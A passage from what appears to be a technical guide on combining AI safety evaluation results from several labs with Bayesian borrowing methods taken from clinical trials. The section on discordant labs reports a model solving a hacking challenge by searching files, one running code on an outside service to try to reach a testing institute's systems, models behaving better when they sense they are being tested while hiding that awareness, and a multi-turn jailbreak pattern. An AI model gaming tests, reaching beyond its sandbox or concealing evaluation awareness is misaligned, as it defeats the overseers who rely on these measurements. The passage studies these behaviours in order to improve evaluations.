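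Sources that differ only slightly from the target are the hardest to exclude. *A flexible Bayesian framework for individualized inference via adaptive borrowing* (2021) tested a version of its method designed for many sources on 50 sources that matched the target and 50 that differed from it to varying degrees. The method did not reliably identify sources less than 0.4 standard deviations from the target. These mistakes added some bias but didn't greatly increase the overall error. This is reassuring when small differences are harmless, but less so when a team needs to know whether a violation rate is above a limit.

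### Sorting labs into groups

Clustering methods can put labs A to D in one group and the target in another. They usually use a Dirichlet process, a prior over ways of dividing items into groups that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Each lab, and the target, either joins an existing group or starts a new one, and all members of a group have the same rate.

Before we use the target's data, its chance of joining a group is proportional to the group's size. A concentration parameter sets how readily new groups form. If that parameter is 1, with A to D in one group and E alone in another, the target is initially four times as likely to join A to D as E. After 14 violations in 40, the chances are 37% that it belongs with A to D, 16% that it belongs with E and 47% that it has its own rate. The estimate is about 32%, much closer to the observed 35% than the previous method's 19%. This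 method still favors the larger group.

*Nonparametric Bayesian approach for dynamic borrowing of historical control data* compared clustering with the MAP prior in simulated trials. Each trial had 20 new control patients and eight earlier control groups of 60 patients. In the last three scenarios below, the true response rate was 50% in the new control group and 20% in the discordant groups.

| Scenario | Patients' worth borrowed: MAP | Patients' worth borrowed: clustering | Bias in points: MAP | Bias in points: clustering |
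|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups identical | 123 | 374 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Ordinary variation, tau of 0.5 | 22 | 116 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Two of eight discordant | 10 | 198 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Four of eight discordant | 7 | 129 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| All eight discordant | 65 | 193 | 17.3 | 12.1 |

With two discordant groups, clustering borrowed nearly 20 times as much as the MAP prior and had less bias. Power to detect a real treatment effect was 79% with clustering, 64% with the MAP prior and 47% with the new trial's data alone. When all eight groups were discordant, neither method protected the estimate well, because the new trial had too few patients to outweigh eight old groups that agreed with each other.

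The second row matters more for AI evaluations because their harnesses probably differ by degrees instead of falling into a few groups with identical rates. In that row, the false-positive rate was 3.9% for clustering and 2.8% for the MAP prior, against a target of 2.5%. The gap was much wider in a second set of simulations with larger samples (five earlier groups of 100 patients and 60 new controls). Under ordinary variation, clustering had a false-positive rate of 13%, compared with 2.7% for a standard exchangeable model, because it treated similar groups as identical and so understated the uncertainty. When one of the five groups was discordant and the rest were identical, clustering had higher power than the exchangeable model (79% against 61%) but still had a higher false-positive rate (4.0% against 2.6%).

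In the altered spondylitis data, clustering borrowed information equivalent to 139 patients, down from 174 before the alteration, while the MAP prior borrowed the equivalent of 11, down from 37. The practical benefit of clustering was smaller than one would expect from these figures, partly because the treated group had only 23 patients. The standard deviation of the estimated treatment effect was 12.2 points with clustering and 14.2 with the MAP prior.

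Ohigashi and colleagues found a similar spread between methods in an Alzheimer's trial with 55 new control patients and five earlier control groups. Average cognitive decline was 4.8 points in the new group and 8.7, 8.0, 4.4, 6.1 and 5.1 in the earlier ones. Clustering almost completely ignored the first two earlier groups and borrowed the equivalent of 259 patients from the others. The MAP prior borrowed the equivalent of 9 patients. Every method's interval for the treatment effect included zero, so the main conclusion was the same, but a reader could not tell from that interval alone how much the earlier data had counted.

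A less common approach forms the groups before the target test. *Bayesian clustering prior with overlapping indices* measures how much the sources' distributions overlap, clusters the sources and builds a prior from the clusters, which the team could publish in advance. This prior would probably separate lab E from the rest, but without target data it couldn't show which group the target belongs to.

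### One discount for each lab

A power prior reduces a source's influence by raising its likelihood to a power aᵢ between 0 and 1. For violation counts, and with a uniform starting prior, this gives

Beta(1 + Σaᵢyᵢ, 1 + Σaᵢ(nᵢ − yᵢ)).

A discount of 0.025 makes each lab's 200 items count as 5. Leaving out the small starting prior, labs A to D together then contribute Beta(3.5, 16.5), which is almost the same as the earlier MAP prior for a tau of 0.5. Adding lab E with the same discount would raise the mean from 17.5% to 25%, but with a discount of 0.0025 for lab E, the mean would rise only to 18.4%.

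Setting a separate discount for each source is the easiest method to explain and to check by hand. Alt, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide free software for this, *hdbayes*, and recommend trying several values. Justifying the discounts is difficult. The team should choose each one from a description of the harness, not from the rate, just as it does when deciding which sources to admit.

The alternative is to estimate the discounts from the data. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets the discount from the overlap between the old and new rates:

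a = 2 × the smaller of P(target rate > source rate) and P(target rate < source rate).

With 8 violations in 40 target items, lab E's discount factor is practically zero, as it should be. The factors for labs A to D are roughly 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7, so together these labs would add more than 500 items to the target's 40. The formula counts a failure to detect a difference as evidence of agreement, and a small target test rarely detects a difference. The formula was designed for a single earlier study, and the paper suggests reducing the factor when that study is much larger than the new one.

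A fully Bayesian version gives each discount its own prior and estimates the discounts along with the rate. It needs plenty of target data. In the spondylitis trial, with only six new placebo patients, Ohigashi and colleagues found that all eight estimated discounts stayed near 0.5, where the prior had put them. In the Alzheimer's trial, the discounts were lower for the two discordant groups.

The commensurate prior lets the target's rate differ from the source's:

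θ* ~ Normal(θₛ, 1/κ),

where θₛ is the source's log odds and κ measures how closely the two agree. When the data suggest a large κ, the target borrows more. According to *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data*, the method was developed for one external source, and an extension to several assumed that they were homogeneous. That assumption fails here. Merging all five labs would give 250 violations in 1,000 items, or 25%, a rate that none of them observed. The bias model with a horseshoe prior applies the same idea to several sources without merging them.

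van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues (2017), in *Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials*, compared several of these methods in simulations based on leukemia trials, with three earlier trials and 150 patients per group. The false-positive rate should have been 5%.

| Method | Power, small differences between trials | False positives, small differences | False positives, large differences |
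|---|---|---|---|
| New trial alone | 69% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| MAP prior | 76% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Robust MAP prior | 74% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Power prior, discount fixed at 0.5 | 84% | 6.8% | 42.8% |
| Power prior, estimated discount | 82% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| Commensurate prior (Murray version) | 83% | 8.6% | 17.2% |

The power priors and the commensurate prior gained more power when trials were similar but produced many more false positives when they weren't. Van Rosmalen and colleagues merged the three earlier trials before applying those methods, so the table doesn't show how well discounting by source works. It does show that a fixed discount of 0.5 is far too generous when sources differ a lot, which is why 0.025 is not unreasonably harsh for lab results.

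### How measurement laboratories reach a consensus

National measurement institutes have a similar problem when they measure the same object, such as a mass standard, and their values differ by more than their stated uncertainties can account for. They often start by calculating a weighted average and the Q statistic used above. If Q is too large, they have several options.

One way to handle a lab that disagrees with the others is to find the largest group of labs whose results are consistent with one another and average only those. In the example, these are labs A to D, with a consensus of 17.6%. Another is to use the median, which is 18% here and would still be 18% if lab E had reported 95%. A third is to keep every lab and multiply all the uncertainties by the Birge ratio, √(Q/(k − 1)), which is 5.2 for the five labs. The weighted average is then 26%, with a range of 14% to 44%. In 2018,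 CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, similarly multiplied the uncertainties of the conflicting measurements of the gravitational constant by 3.9.

These rules solve a different problem from the fourth team's. A mass standard has one true mass, so if two careful labs disagree, at least one has made an error or understated its uncertainty. But a model's true violation rate can differ between two harnesses. The interval around a consensus value, like any interval for an average, is also too narrow to use as a prior for the target.

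Some of the institutes' working habits are more useful to AI evaluators than their formulas. In formal comparisons, the coordinating institute asks a lab with an anomalous result to check for numerical errors but doesn't reveal the size or direction of the anomaly, so the lab can't search only for mistakes that would bring its result closer to the others. The published report also lists every lab's difference from the consensus, including labs whose results didn't contribute to it. A team that discounts lab E's 55% should likewise publish it next to the pooled estimate.

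### Choosing a method

The numbers in this table are rough guides. Labs that share a judge or a prompt set count as one source.

| Independent sources | Target data | Item-level results | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Small test | No | Usually the target results alone; if the team must borrow, a power prior with a low discount fixed in advance |
| Two or three | None or a small test | No | Report each source separately, because no method can identify the discordant one |
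| Four to seven | None | No | EXNEX or heavy-tailed effects, with and without the discordant lab |
| Four to seven | Small test | No | EXNEX with a switch for every lab and a vague component for the target |
| Eight or more | Dozens of items or more | No | EXNEX, with Dirichlet clustering as a comparison |
| Two or more | None or a small test | Yes | Rescore a sample from every lab with one checked judge, look for shared items, then fit a model with item effects; with four or more sources, add EXNEX or heavy-tailed lab effects |

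## When the source that disagrees may be the correct one

The methods in the previous section discount lab E because its 55% is far from the other four labs' 17.5%. This makes sense only if a lab is about as likely to err upward as downward, which is usually false for capability tests. A missing tool, confusing instructions or a small token budget may make a model fail a task it could otherwise do, but a model will rarely complete a task that is beyond it. If the five results were success rates on hacking tasks, lab E might be the only lab that tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, and EXNEX would then set aside the best evidence available.

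To estimate violation rates among ordinary customers, elicitation should match the target setting, so a lab can elicit too strongly or too weakly. But if the fourth team wants to know how often a determined attacker succeeds, weak attacks make the measured rate too low, just as weak elicitation lowers a capability score.

### Scores that rose when someone else ran the test

In early 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. A score of 0 matched a reference solution given to the model, and 1 matched a human expert's solution. The model's system card reports an average of 0.2386 and describes the improvement over the previous model as very mild and within the noise. The previous model, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, had scored about 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from it on the same tasks.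 The two testers' scores for the same model therefore differed by about 0.30, compared with a difference of about 0.03 between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic had modified the tasks and warned that infrastructure differences made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. Weaker elicitation is a likely reason for the gap, but not the only possible one. Both models are now far behind the best. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.97, but on a pass-or-fail scale that can't be compared with the older scores.

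Errors in this direction matter because developers use such tests to rule out dangerous abilities. On another task in the same system card, Anthropic would have considered the model's result a warning sign if 20% of its attempts had succeeded. The model succeeded in 4 of 30, so two more successes would have been enough. Anthropic repeatedly refined its prompts by studying failures, but METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) points out that nobody can prove that an elicitation technique can't be improved further. A larger token budget alone may improve performance. OpenAI cites tests on simulated computer networks by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

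According to OpenAI, outside testers at AISI found a single attack pattern that made GPT-5.5 give forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They built a custom harness that preserved the pattern over many turns of a conversation. A lab that tried only simple prompts could have reported a much lower violation rate for the same model.

A more recent disagreement concerned how to interpret evidence that both sides had seen. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August 2026 acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's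 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's later findings that Anthropic had already passed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

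We can't infer from these cases how often outsiders find more than developers do, because agreement attracts less attention. Outside reviews also have limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Analysts can rarely turn findings like these into counts for a meta-analysis, but the findings are still a reason to take a high result from an outsider seriously.

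### Modeling a shortfall

The simplest alternative to averaging is to treat every capability score as a lower bound. In the earlier example of three labs with success rates of 5%, 10% and 60%, suppose the last lab's model solved 30 of 50 tasks. If those successes are genuine, we can be 95% confident that the model's success rate in that harness is at least about 48%. Because we picked the highest of three results, a cautious correction lowers the bound to about 45%, but the other two labs' lower scores don't reduce it further.

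A lower bound doesn't estimate how much better the model could do. To do that, the analyst can model under-elicitation as an error that only goes one way:

θᵢ = c − uᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0.

Here θᵢ is the log odds of success in lab i's harness, c is the log odds with full elicitation at a stated budget, and uᵢ is the lab's shortfall. Economists use similar models, called stochastic frontiers, to estimate the most a firm could produce from its inputs.

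Suppose the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution with mean s, all values of c are equally likely beforehand, and sampling error is small enough to ignore. Then c can't be below the highest observed log odds. Above that point, raising c by x multiplies the likelihood of each lab's result by exp(−x/s), and the joint likelihood of all k labs' results by exp(−kx/s). The posterior for c therefore starts at the highest result and has a mean s/k above it.

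We can apply this to labs A to E by treating their results as success rates. The five labs' log odds are on average 1.4 below lab E's (counting lab E's own gap as zero), so we set s to 1.4. The model's median estimate of the success rate under full elicitation is 60%, with a 95% chance that the rate is below 74%. The ordinary random-effects model put the center at 23%.

The one-sided model is fragile because its estimate depends almost entirely on the highest score. If lab E's 55% came from a scoring fault, removing it would lower the estimate from 60% to about 20%. The analyst can add a second error term, which can be positive or negative, to represent sampling error and faulty scoring. But the analyst can't tell from five results whether four labs fell short or one lab scored too generously, so the answer would depend mainly on the priors for the two kinds of error.

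With so few labs, it is usually better to report the highest result that survives a check of its transcripts, together with its harness, budget and number of attempts. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound if performance is still improving when the evaluators stop. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success, because an attack that succeeds only 5% of the time can still be affordable. If each attempt costs $10, an attacker who can recognize success will pay about $200 on average to get one.

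### How a high score can be wrong

Taking the highest of many noisy results overstates the true rate. Suppose a lab tries 20 prompts on 40 items each, and the model's true rate is 17.5% under every prompt. The prompt with the highest rate will show about 29% on average. To avoid this, the lab can choose the prompt on one set of items and report the rate on another. An analyst who chooses the lab with the highest rate has a similar problem, although it is smaller when the tests are large. If five labs each ran 200 items at a true rate of 17.5%, the highest reported rate would be about 21% on average. Picking the highest of several noisy results can't by itself explain lab E's 55%.

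A maximum can also credit a model with a result that a user wouldn't get. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to speed up a program that trains models, and each attempt was scored by the highest speed it reached at any point. One attempt reached more than seven times the original speed, compared with about four times for the reference solution. The model then broke its working code and finished with a worse program than it started with. The sevenfold result is evidence of what the model can do, but a user who left the model unattended would have ended up with the worse program.

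Other high scores come from solving tasks in unintended ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got credit on one hacking challenge by searching the file system for the answer instead of exploiting the intended weakness. In a more extreme case described by AISI, a configuration error had made a hacking test impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. A program that checks only the final answer will count a shortcut like this as a solved task if it works. Only a review of the transcripts can distinguish these successes from real ones, as with the GPT-5.4 estimate that fell from 13 hours to 6.

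A judge may also pass failed attempts, or the model may have seen the questions in training. METR checked DeepSeek-V3 for the second problem by giving it the original questions from a science test, reworded versions, and 18 unpublished questions. The scores were similar on all three sets, so memorized answers were unlikely to explain the result.

In a violation test, the corresponding fault is a judge that flags too many answers. If the true violation rate were 17.5% and lab E's judge caught 95% of violations, it would have to flag about 47% of safe answers to report a 55% violation rate. About 70% of the flagged answers would then be false alarms, and a person could discover this by reading flagged answers for an afternoon.

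### When the majority is wrong in the same way

Labs can also agree because the model behaves differently in all their tests than it does in use. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. If awareness lowers the violation rate by a similar amount at every lab, the labs will agree on a rate that is too low.

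To see why more labs don't help, we can write lab i's log odds as

θᵢ = θ + b + δᵢ,

where θ is the log odds in real use, b is the bias that all the labs share, and δᵢ is the lab's own difference. When we compare two labs, b cancels out, so the estimate of tau contains no information about it. Averaging over more labs reduces the effect of the δᵢ but leaves b unchanged.

With a tau of 0.25, the results from labs A to D gave a prior worth 78 target items. Also allowing for a shared bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces that to about 19. This calculation treats b as equally likely to be positive or negative. Since awareness seems more likely to make a model behave well, the team should also consider moving the center of the prior upward.

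The fourth team's own 40 items don't solve this problem if the model recognizes them as a test too, and reading transcripts may not reveal whether it does. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model had identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%, so the problem was becoming more common and harder to see. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing such awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests before release indicate a weakening of several properties that let people monitor AI systems.

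Awareness doesn't always change the result. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release. The model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of samples, compared with 0% in versions without that pressure, but it still answered correctly. The best evidence about b comes from giving one model the same requests in both obviously artificial and realistic settings, or from monitoring real use after a limited release.

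This is another reason not to dismiss lab E. If labs A to D used familiar public benchmarks and lab E used realistic work files and email accounts, the model may have been less likely to recognize lab E's evaluation as a test. Lab E's result would then be the best guide to how the model behaves in the product.

Shared incentives can have a similar effect. A developer benefits from low violation rates and from capability scores that stay below the thresholds in its own safety policy. It also decides when to stop improving a prompt. This can bias the result even if nobody cheats, because a team will often investigate a surprisingly high score but accept a reassuring one without checking it. It will therefore find more of the faults that raise scores than of those that lower them.

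Suppose lab A is the developer and labs B to D are contractors it hired. The four labs then share an incentive, and the analyst should consider counting their results as one source. Lab E might have the opposite incentive if it sells safety tests or competes with the developer. These incentives are a good reason to check every lab's transcripts equally carefully, but they don't show which lab is wrong.

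### Deciding with a limit of 40%

Suppose the fourth team will deploy the model only if its violation rate in the product is below 40%. Based on labs A to D alone, with a tau of 0.5, the chance that the rate exceeds this limit is about 2%. A method that discounts lab E almost completely gives nearly the same answer.

Now suppose that lab E used tools like the product's and had people read every answer. After comparing the descriptions of the harnesses, the team thinks there is a 20% chance that lab E's harness is the representative one. If it is, the product's rate is probably near 55%, but with the same tau there is still a 12% chance that it is below 40%. The chance of exceeding the limit is therefore

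0.20 × 0.88 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.19.

A reader who sees only the mean estimate would miss this, because the mean is 0.80 × 17.6% + 0.20 × 55%, or about 25%, which looks well below the limit.

The 20% is a judgment about relevance and shouldn't be based on how far lab E is from the others. In the previous section, EXNEX gave an 88% probability that lab E differed from labs A to D, but we can't use that figure to determine whether the product belongs with lab E or with the other four.

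Whether a 19% chance is acceptable depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of deploying when the rate is above the limit, and D the cost of holding the model back when the rate is below it. If p is the chance that the rate is above the limit, the team should hold back when pL is greater than (1 − p)D, or

p > D/(D + L).

If a needless delay costs $100,000 and a bad deployment costs $1 million, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The expected cost is $192,000 for deploying and $81,000 for holding back, so the team should hold back. That decision stays the same as long as the probability that lab E's harness is the representative one is above about 8%. If the two mistakes cost the same amount, the threshold would be 50% and the team should deploy.

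The team can also investigate before deciding. A check that settled the question would avoid both mistakes, so it is worth up to $81,000 in this example, enough to pay for reading many transcripts.

The target test can also resolve much of the uncertainty about which side is right. If the team finds 8 violations in 40 items, the probability that lab E's harness is the representative one falls from 20% to about 1%. With 16 violations, it rises to about 37%. But this works only if the target test doesn't share the suspected fault. If labs A to D all used a judge that misses most violations, and the team scores its own 40 answers with that judge, 8 reported violations are about equally likely whichever side is right, so the probability stays near 20%.

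### Investigate before discounting

The team should start with transcripts and code from all five labs, and remove the labs' names and scores before anyone reads them. A useful sample is 20 answers that lab E flagged and 20 that labs A to D scored as safe. If lab E's judge flags far too much, about 14 of its 20 will be false alarms. If the other labs' judge catches only 30% of violations and the true rate is 55%, about 9 of their 20 "safe" answers will be violations. The readers should also look for empty answers, broken tools and exhausted token budgets, any of which can make a model look safer or less capable than it is.

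Next, each side's judge should score the other side's stored answers, which requires no new runs of the model. If the gap disappears, the judges caused it, and the team can correct or rescore the faulty results. In the three government institutes' exercise, joint debugging brought two scores on a mathematics test much closer together without any discounting.

If the gap remains, the labs should swap test items and rerun about 50 of them in each other's harnesses, which is enough to distinguish a rate near 18% from one near 55%. If lab E's items produce the high rate, the labs should determine whose items better resemble the customers' requests, and if its harness does, whose harness better resembles the product. For capability tests, the labs should also run a common harness with strong tools and a generous budget. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in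 Codex, its programming agent, so that no result depends only on a stripped-down interface.

If the team can explain why two results differ, it does not need to discount either one statistically. It should correct a faulty result if it can, and exclude it otherwise. If both results are valid but apply to different conditions, it should keep the one that matches the target and report the other separately. The team should use EXNEX or a heavy-tailed model only if the difference is still unexplained after these checks. It should also publish the chance of exceeding the limit under several assumptions, for example a 5%, 20% and 50% chance that the discordant lab is right.

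## Checking the procedure before use and reporting the result

The fourth team now has a prior, a weight for the vague component and a limit of 40%. Before it runs its 40 target items, it can work out how often this combination would lead it to the wrong decision.

The procedure can result in deploying a model whose true violation rate is above the limit (a false clearance) or holding back one whose rate is below it (a needless hold). In a drug trial, the corresponding mistakes are approving a drug that doesn't work (a false positive) and missing one that does. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a drug that works, so here power is the chance of clearing a safe model.

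The team will use the rule from the previous section, which weighed how bad each of the two mistakes would be. Under this rule, the team deploys if the probability that the rate exceeds 40% is below 1/11, or about 9%.

### Simulating the test before running it

The team picks a true violation rate, generates many sets of 40 results at that rate, applies its rule to each set and counts the mistakes. It repeats this for other true rates, including some far from what the other labs found. It also runs the same checks on an analysis that ignores the other labs. With 10,000 simulated tests, an estimated error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

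In this simple case, the team doesn't need a simulation, because 40 items have only 41 possible counts and the binomial formula gives the exact probability of each. The table uses the Beta(4, 16) MAP prior and the uniform vague component from earlier sections.

| True rate | Mistake | No borrowing | Robust prior, w = 0.5 | Robust prior, w = 0.2 | MAP prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Needless hold | 9% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
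| 30% | Needless hold | 56% | 30% | 19% | 12% |
| Just above 40% | False clearance | 7% | 21% | 32% | 44% |
| 45% | False clearance | 2% | 8% | 13% | 21% |
| 50% | False clearance | 0.3% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Most violations the team would accept | | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

Borrowing helps a great deal if the true rate is 30%, but it does a lot of harm if the rate is just above the limit. The vague component reduces that harm, but with w at 0.2, the team would still clear almost a third of models whose true rate is just above the limit.

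If the test has complications, the team needs a simulation that includes them. Suppose the team's judge catches only 80% of violations. A model with a true rate of 50% then looks like one with a rate of 40%, and the chance of clearing it with w at 0.2 rises from 4% to 32%. Or suppose the 40 items are 8 questions in 5 wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings. The counts then vary more, and the chance of clearing the model rises from 4% to roughly 15%. Either fault could matter more than the choice of w.

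### The price of borrowing

The last row of the table shows why the false clearances rise. Once the other labs' results are fixed, the team's decision depends only on its own count, so borrowing affects the decision only by changing the highest count the team will accept. A team that ignored the other labs' results but accepted up to 14 violations would make the same mistakes at every true rate.

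*Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) describes a 2020 proof of a general version of this. Whenever one test has the highest power against every alternative at a given false-positive rate, borrowing can't increase power without raising the maximum false-positive rate, even if the method discounts old data that conflict with the new.

*Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends comparing a borrowing method with an ordinary test set to the same false-positive rate. In one of its examples, a trial with 25 new patients borrowed data from 20 earlier ones, and the nominal false-positive rate was 2.5%. When the earlier patients came from a population where the drug worked, counting each of them as half a patient raised the average false-positive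 rate to 12.1%. The rate ranged from 0.7% to 41.9%, depending on the earlier results the simulation produced. With a method that adjusted the discount to the data, the rate averaged 10.5% and never exceeded 21.2%. Neither method had more power than an ordinary test with the same false-positive rate.

Adaptive borrowing can even reduce power. With the earlier data increased to 1,000 patients, some moderately good results counted as success while somewhat better ones did not. The fourth team can rule out such a reversal by listing its decision for every violation count from 0 to 40 and checking that it never switches from "hold" to "deploy" as the count increases.

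When a team tests whether a new model version is safer than the old one, it can borrow other labs' results for the old version only. If those results closely match the ones from the team's own harness, borrowing can reduce false positives and false negatives at once. Weru and colleagues calculated the benefit for a trial with 20 patients per group and 15 earlier controls. If the analyst could be sure that the earlier and current controls differed by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, power rose by up to 9.8 percentage points over a fair comparison. If the difference could be as large as half a standard deviation, the gain shrank to 0.8 points and the maximum false-positive rate was 5.2%. They warn that assuming a narrow range can exaggerate the gain.

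The proof also doesn't cover every case with several questions. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) considers trials that test one drug in several groups of patients, where no single test is best against every alternative. Analysts can then tune borrowing between groups to the alternatives that matter most. A team that tests for several kinds of harm is in a similar position, but most borrowing methods weren't designed to control false positives in that setting either.

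### The case for averaging

Judging the procedure by its worst case is harsh if that case is unlikely. A Bayesian would instead average the mistakes over the rates that the team considers plausible.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the target's rate follows Beta(4, 16), and a 20% chance that the other labs are irrelevant and every rate is equally likely. With the previous section's costs of $1 million for a false clearance and $100,000 for a needless hold, the expected cost of mistakes is about $17,400 without borrowing and $12,300 with w = 0.2. About 1 in 125 of the models the team cleared would be above the limit. Borrowing with this weight is cheaper on average until the chance that the other labs are irrelevant reaches about 52%.

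Simulated trials support the same argument. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* tested a robust MAP prior in a new trial with 30 patients per group. The prior was built from eight earlier trials and gave its vague component a weight of 0.1. Each simulation drew new values for the earlier trials, so the results are averages over many possible sets of historical data.

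| Earlier trials used | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 39% |
| All eight | 2.6% | 53% |
| All eight, with response rates drifting over time | 4.0% | 58% |
| All but the one with the highest control response | 3.5% | 57% |
| Only those with control response rates of 20% or less | 5.3% | 61% |
| The subset most favorable to the drug | 6.2% | 60% |

When the old and new trials were exchangeable and the analyst used all of them, power rose by 14 percentage points while false positives hardly changed. Choosing trials by their results raised the false positives to between 3.5% and 6.2%, depending on how selective the analyst was, and the vague component didn't prevent this. An average is therefore reliable only if the assumptions about how the sources arose are sound.

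The average also depends on the same labs that supplied the prior. If the true rate were 45%, the expected cost would be about $18,000 without borrowing and $133,000 with it. A safety team should report both the average and the error rates near the limit, especially if it works for the developer and would benefit from a clearance.

*Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise in which the number of extra false positives a trial may allow depends on the observed conflict between old and new data. The method changes the threshold for success and leaves the informative prior as it is.

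### Testing in two stages

A team can also run fewer items when its early results agree with the other labs' results, and more when they don't. The 2014 paper by Schmidli and colleagues that introduced the robust MAP prior proposed a two-stage trial that works this way. After the first stage, the statisticians calculate how much information the prior and the new patients together provide about the control group. They then recruit enough additional controls to reach a target. If the first patients conflict with the historical data, the prior contributes less and the trial recruits more controls. *Sample size reassessment in Bayesian hybrid clinical trials* (2025) examines how such designs perform when the interim check comes earlier or later.

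A version for the fourth team could work like this:

1. Run 20 items. If the robust prior (with w at 0.2) puts the chance of exceeding the limit below 2%, stop and deploy. This happens with 5 or fewer violations.
2. Otherwise, run 40 more items and decide from all 60, ignoring the other labs. Under the 9% rule, the team deploys if it has found 18 or fewer violations.

| True rate | Mistake | 40 items, no borrowing | 40 items, w = 0.2 | Two stages | Average items in two stages |
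|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Needless hold | 9% | 0.8% | 2% | 28 |
| 30% | Needless hold | 56% | 19% | 35% | 43 |
| Just above 40% | False clearance | 7% | 32% | 16% | 55 |
| 50% | False clearance | 0.3% | 4% | 2% | 59 |

If the true rate is near 20%, as the other labs report, the team usually stops after 20 items. If the rate is near the limit, the team runs more items and makes half as many false clearances as it would by borrowing in a single test. A team that always ran 60 items and ignored the other labs would make fewer still, wrongly clearing about 7% of models just above the limit. Nearly all of that difference comes from stopping early, so a team that worries most about false clearances could require 4 or fewer violations in the first stage to clear a model early.

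This design works only if the team can run the extra 40 items when it needs them. The team should draw all 60 at random in advance and write both rules down. A team that checks the results whenever it likes, and stops when they look good, will make more false clearances than the table shows.

### What FDA asks for

*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) summarizes the agency's January 2026 draft as a demand for explicit success criteria, thoughtful priors, an advance check of how the design performs, and transparent computation. AI developers are not required to follow the draft, but most of it applies to their tests with little change.

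The FDA wants companies to write the complete prior into the protocol, along with the criterion for success at every point where the trial could stop. The criterion usually has two numbers, a minimum effect and the required probability that the true effect exceeds it. A company can set that probability to control false positives, interpret it directly as a chance of being wrong, or derive it from how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The fourth team used the last approach to get its 9%.

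Companies should then simulate the design over a broad range of conflict, including the case where the drug has no effect. The agency distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from design priors, which generate the true values in a simulation. They should differ, because a team that simulates only from its own MAP prior will conclude that the prior works well. Some design priors should be pessimistic. Companies should also compare a complex design with simpler ones.

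FDA advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a prior borrows. It prefers effective sample size, reported over the whole plausible range of results, with its mean and maximum. It argues that anyone who borrows already believes the old data are relevant, so judging the prior by what would happen if the drug had no effect is inconsistent. It also notes that adaptive methods borrow less when the new data look unlike the old. Both points are reasonable for measuring borrowing, but they don't make false clearances any less harmful.

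After the trial, the report should include the results under priors that borrow more and less, a check for prior-data conflict, and any departures from the plan. Companies should also supply the code, the software version, the random seeds and evidence that the simulation converged.

Some objections that Al-Faruque reports concern this burden. The drug industry group PhRMA said that priors with almost no information need less justification. BIO, a biotechnology group, didn't want Bayesian trials to face heavier documentation requirements than traditional ones. It also asked when companies must control false positives and when they may use another standard, which the draft leaves mostly to case-by-case discussion. The drug company EMD Serono wanted clearer expectations for interim decisions.

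These complaints matter less for a test with 40 items. The calculations in this section take a computer less than a second, and the full prior fits on one line. Sharing data is harder, because harmful requests can be dangerous to publish and a published test item may end up in a model's training data. The team can still publish every count and all of its code, and let an outside reviewer read the items privately.

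### What to report

Suppose the team runs its single test of 40 items and finds 13 violations. This table shows what its report should contain.

| Item | Entry in this example |
|---|---|
| Estimand and decision rule | Violations per request in the product; deploy if the chance of exceeding 40% is below 9% |
| Sources used | Labs A to D, 140 violations in 800 items |
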